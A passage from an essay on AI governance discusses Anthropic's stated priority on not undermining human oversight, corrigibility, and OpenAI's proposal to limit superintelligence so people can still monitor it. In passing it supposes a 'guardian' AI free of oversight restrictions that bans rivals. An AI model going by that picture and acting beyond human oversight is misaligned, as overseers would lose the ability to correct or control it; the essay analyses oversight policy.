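Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. The constitution it published in January 2026 says that Claude should generally put safety ahead of its other aims, even ethics, when they conflict. It defines safety as not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current phase of AI development, and explains that present models may be mistaken or have flawed values. This is corrigibility in Rost's sense, but it covers only the present phase. A guardian whose designers were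 confident of its values might not have the same restriction.

On 30 November, in OpenAI's post *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models do, and the limits would loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. This would address Rost's problem directly, since people could go on judging an AI that never got too far ahead of them. But as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the post doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to one that didn't. The limit would have to apply everywhere to work, so it would be a common rule much like the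 guardian's ban on rivals, and people would need a say over it for the same reasons.
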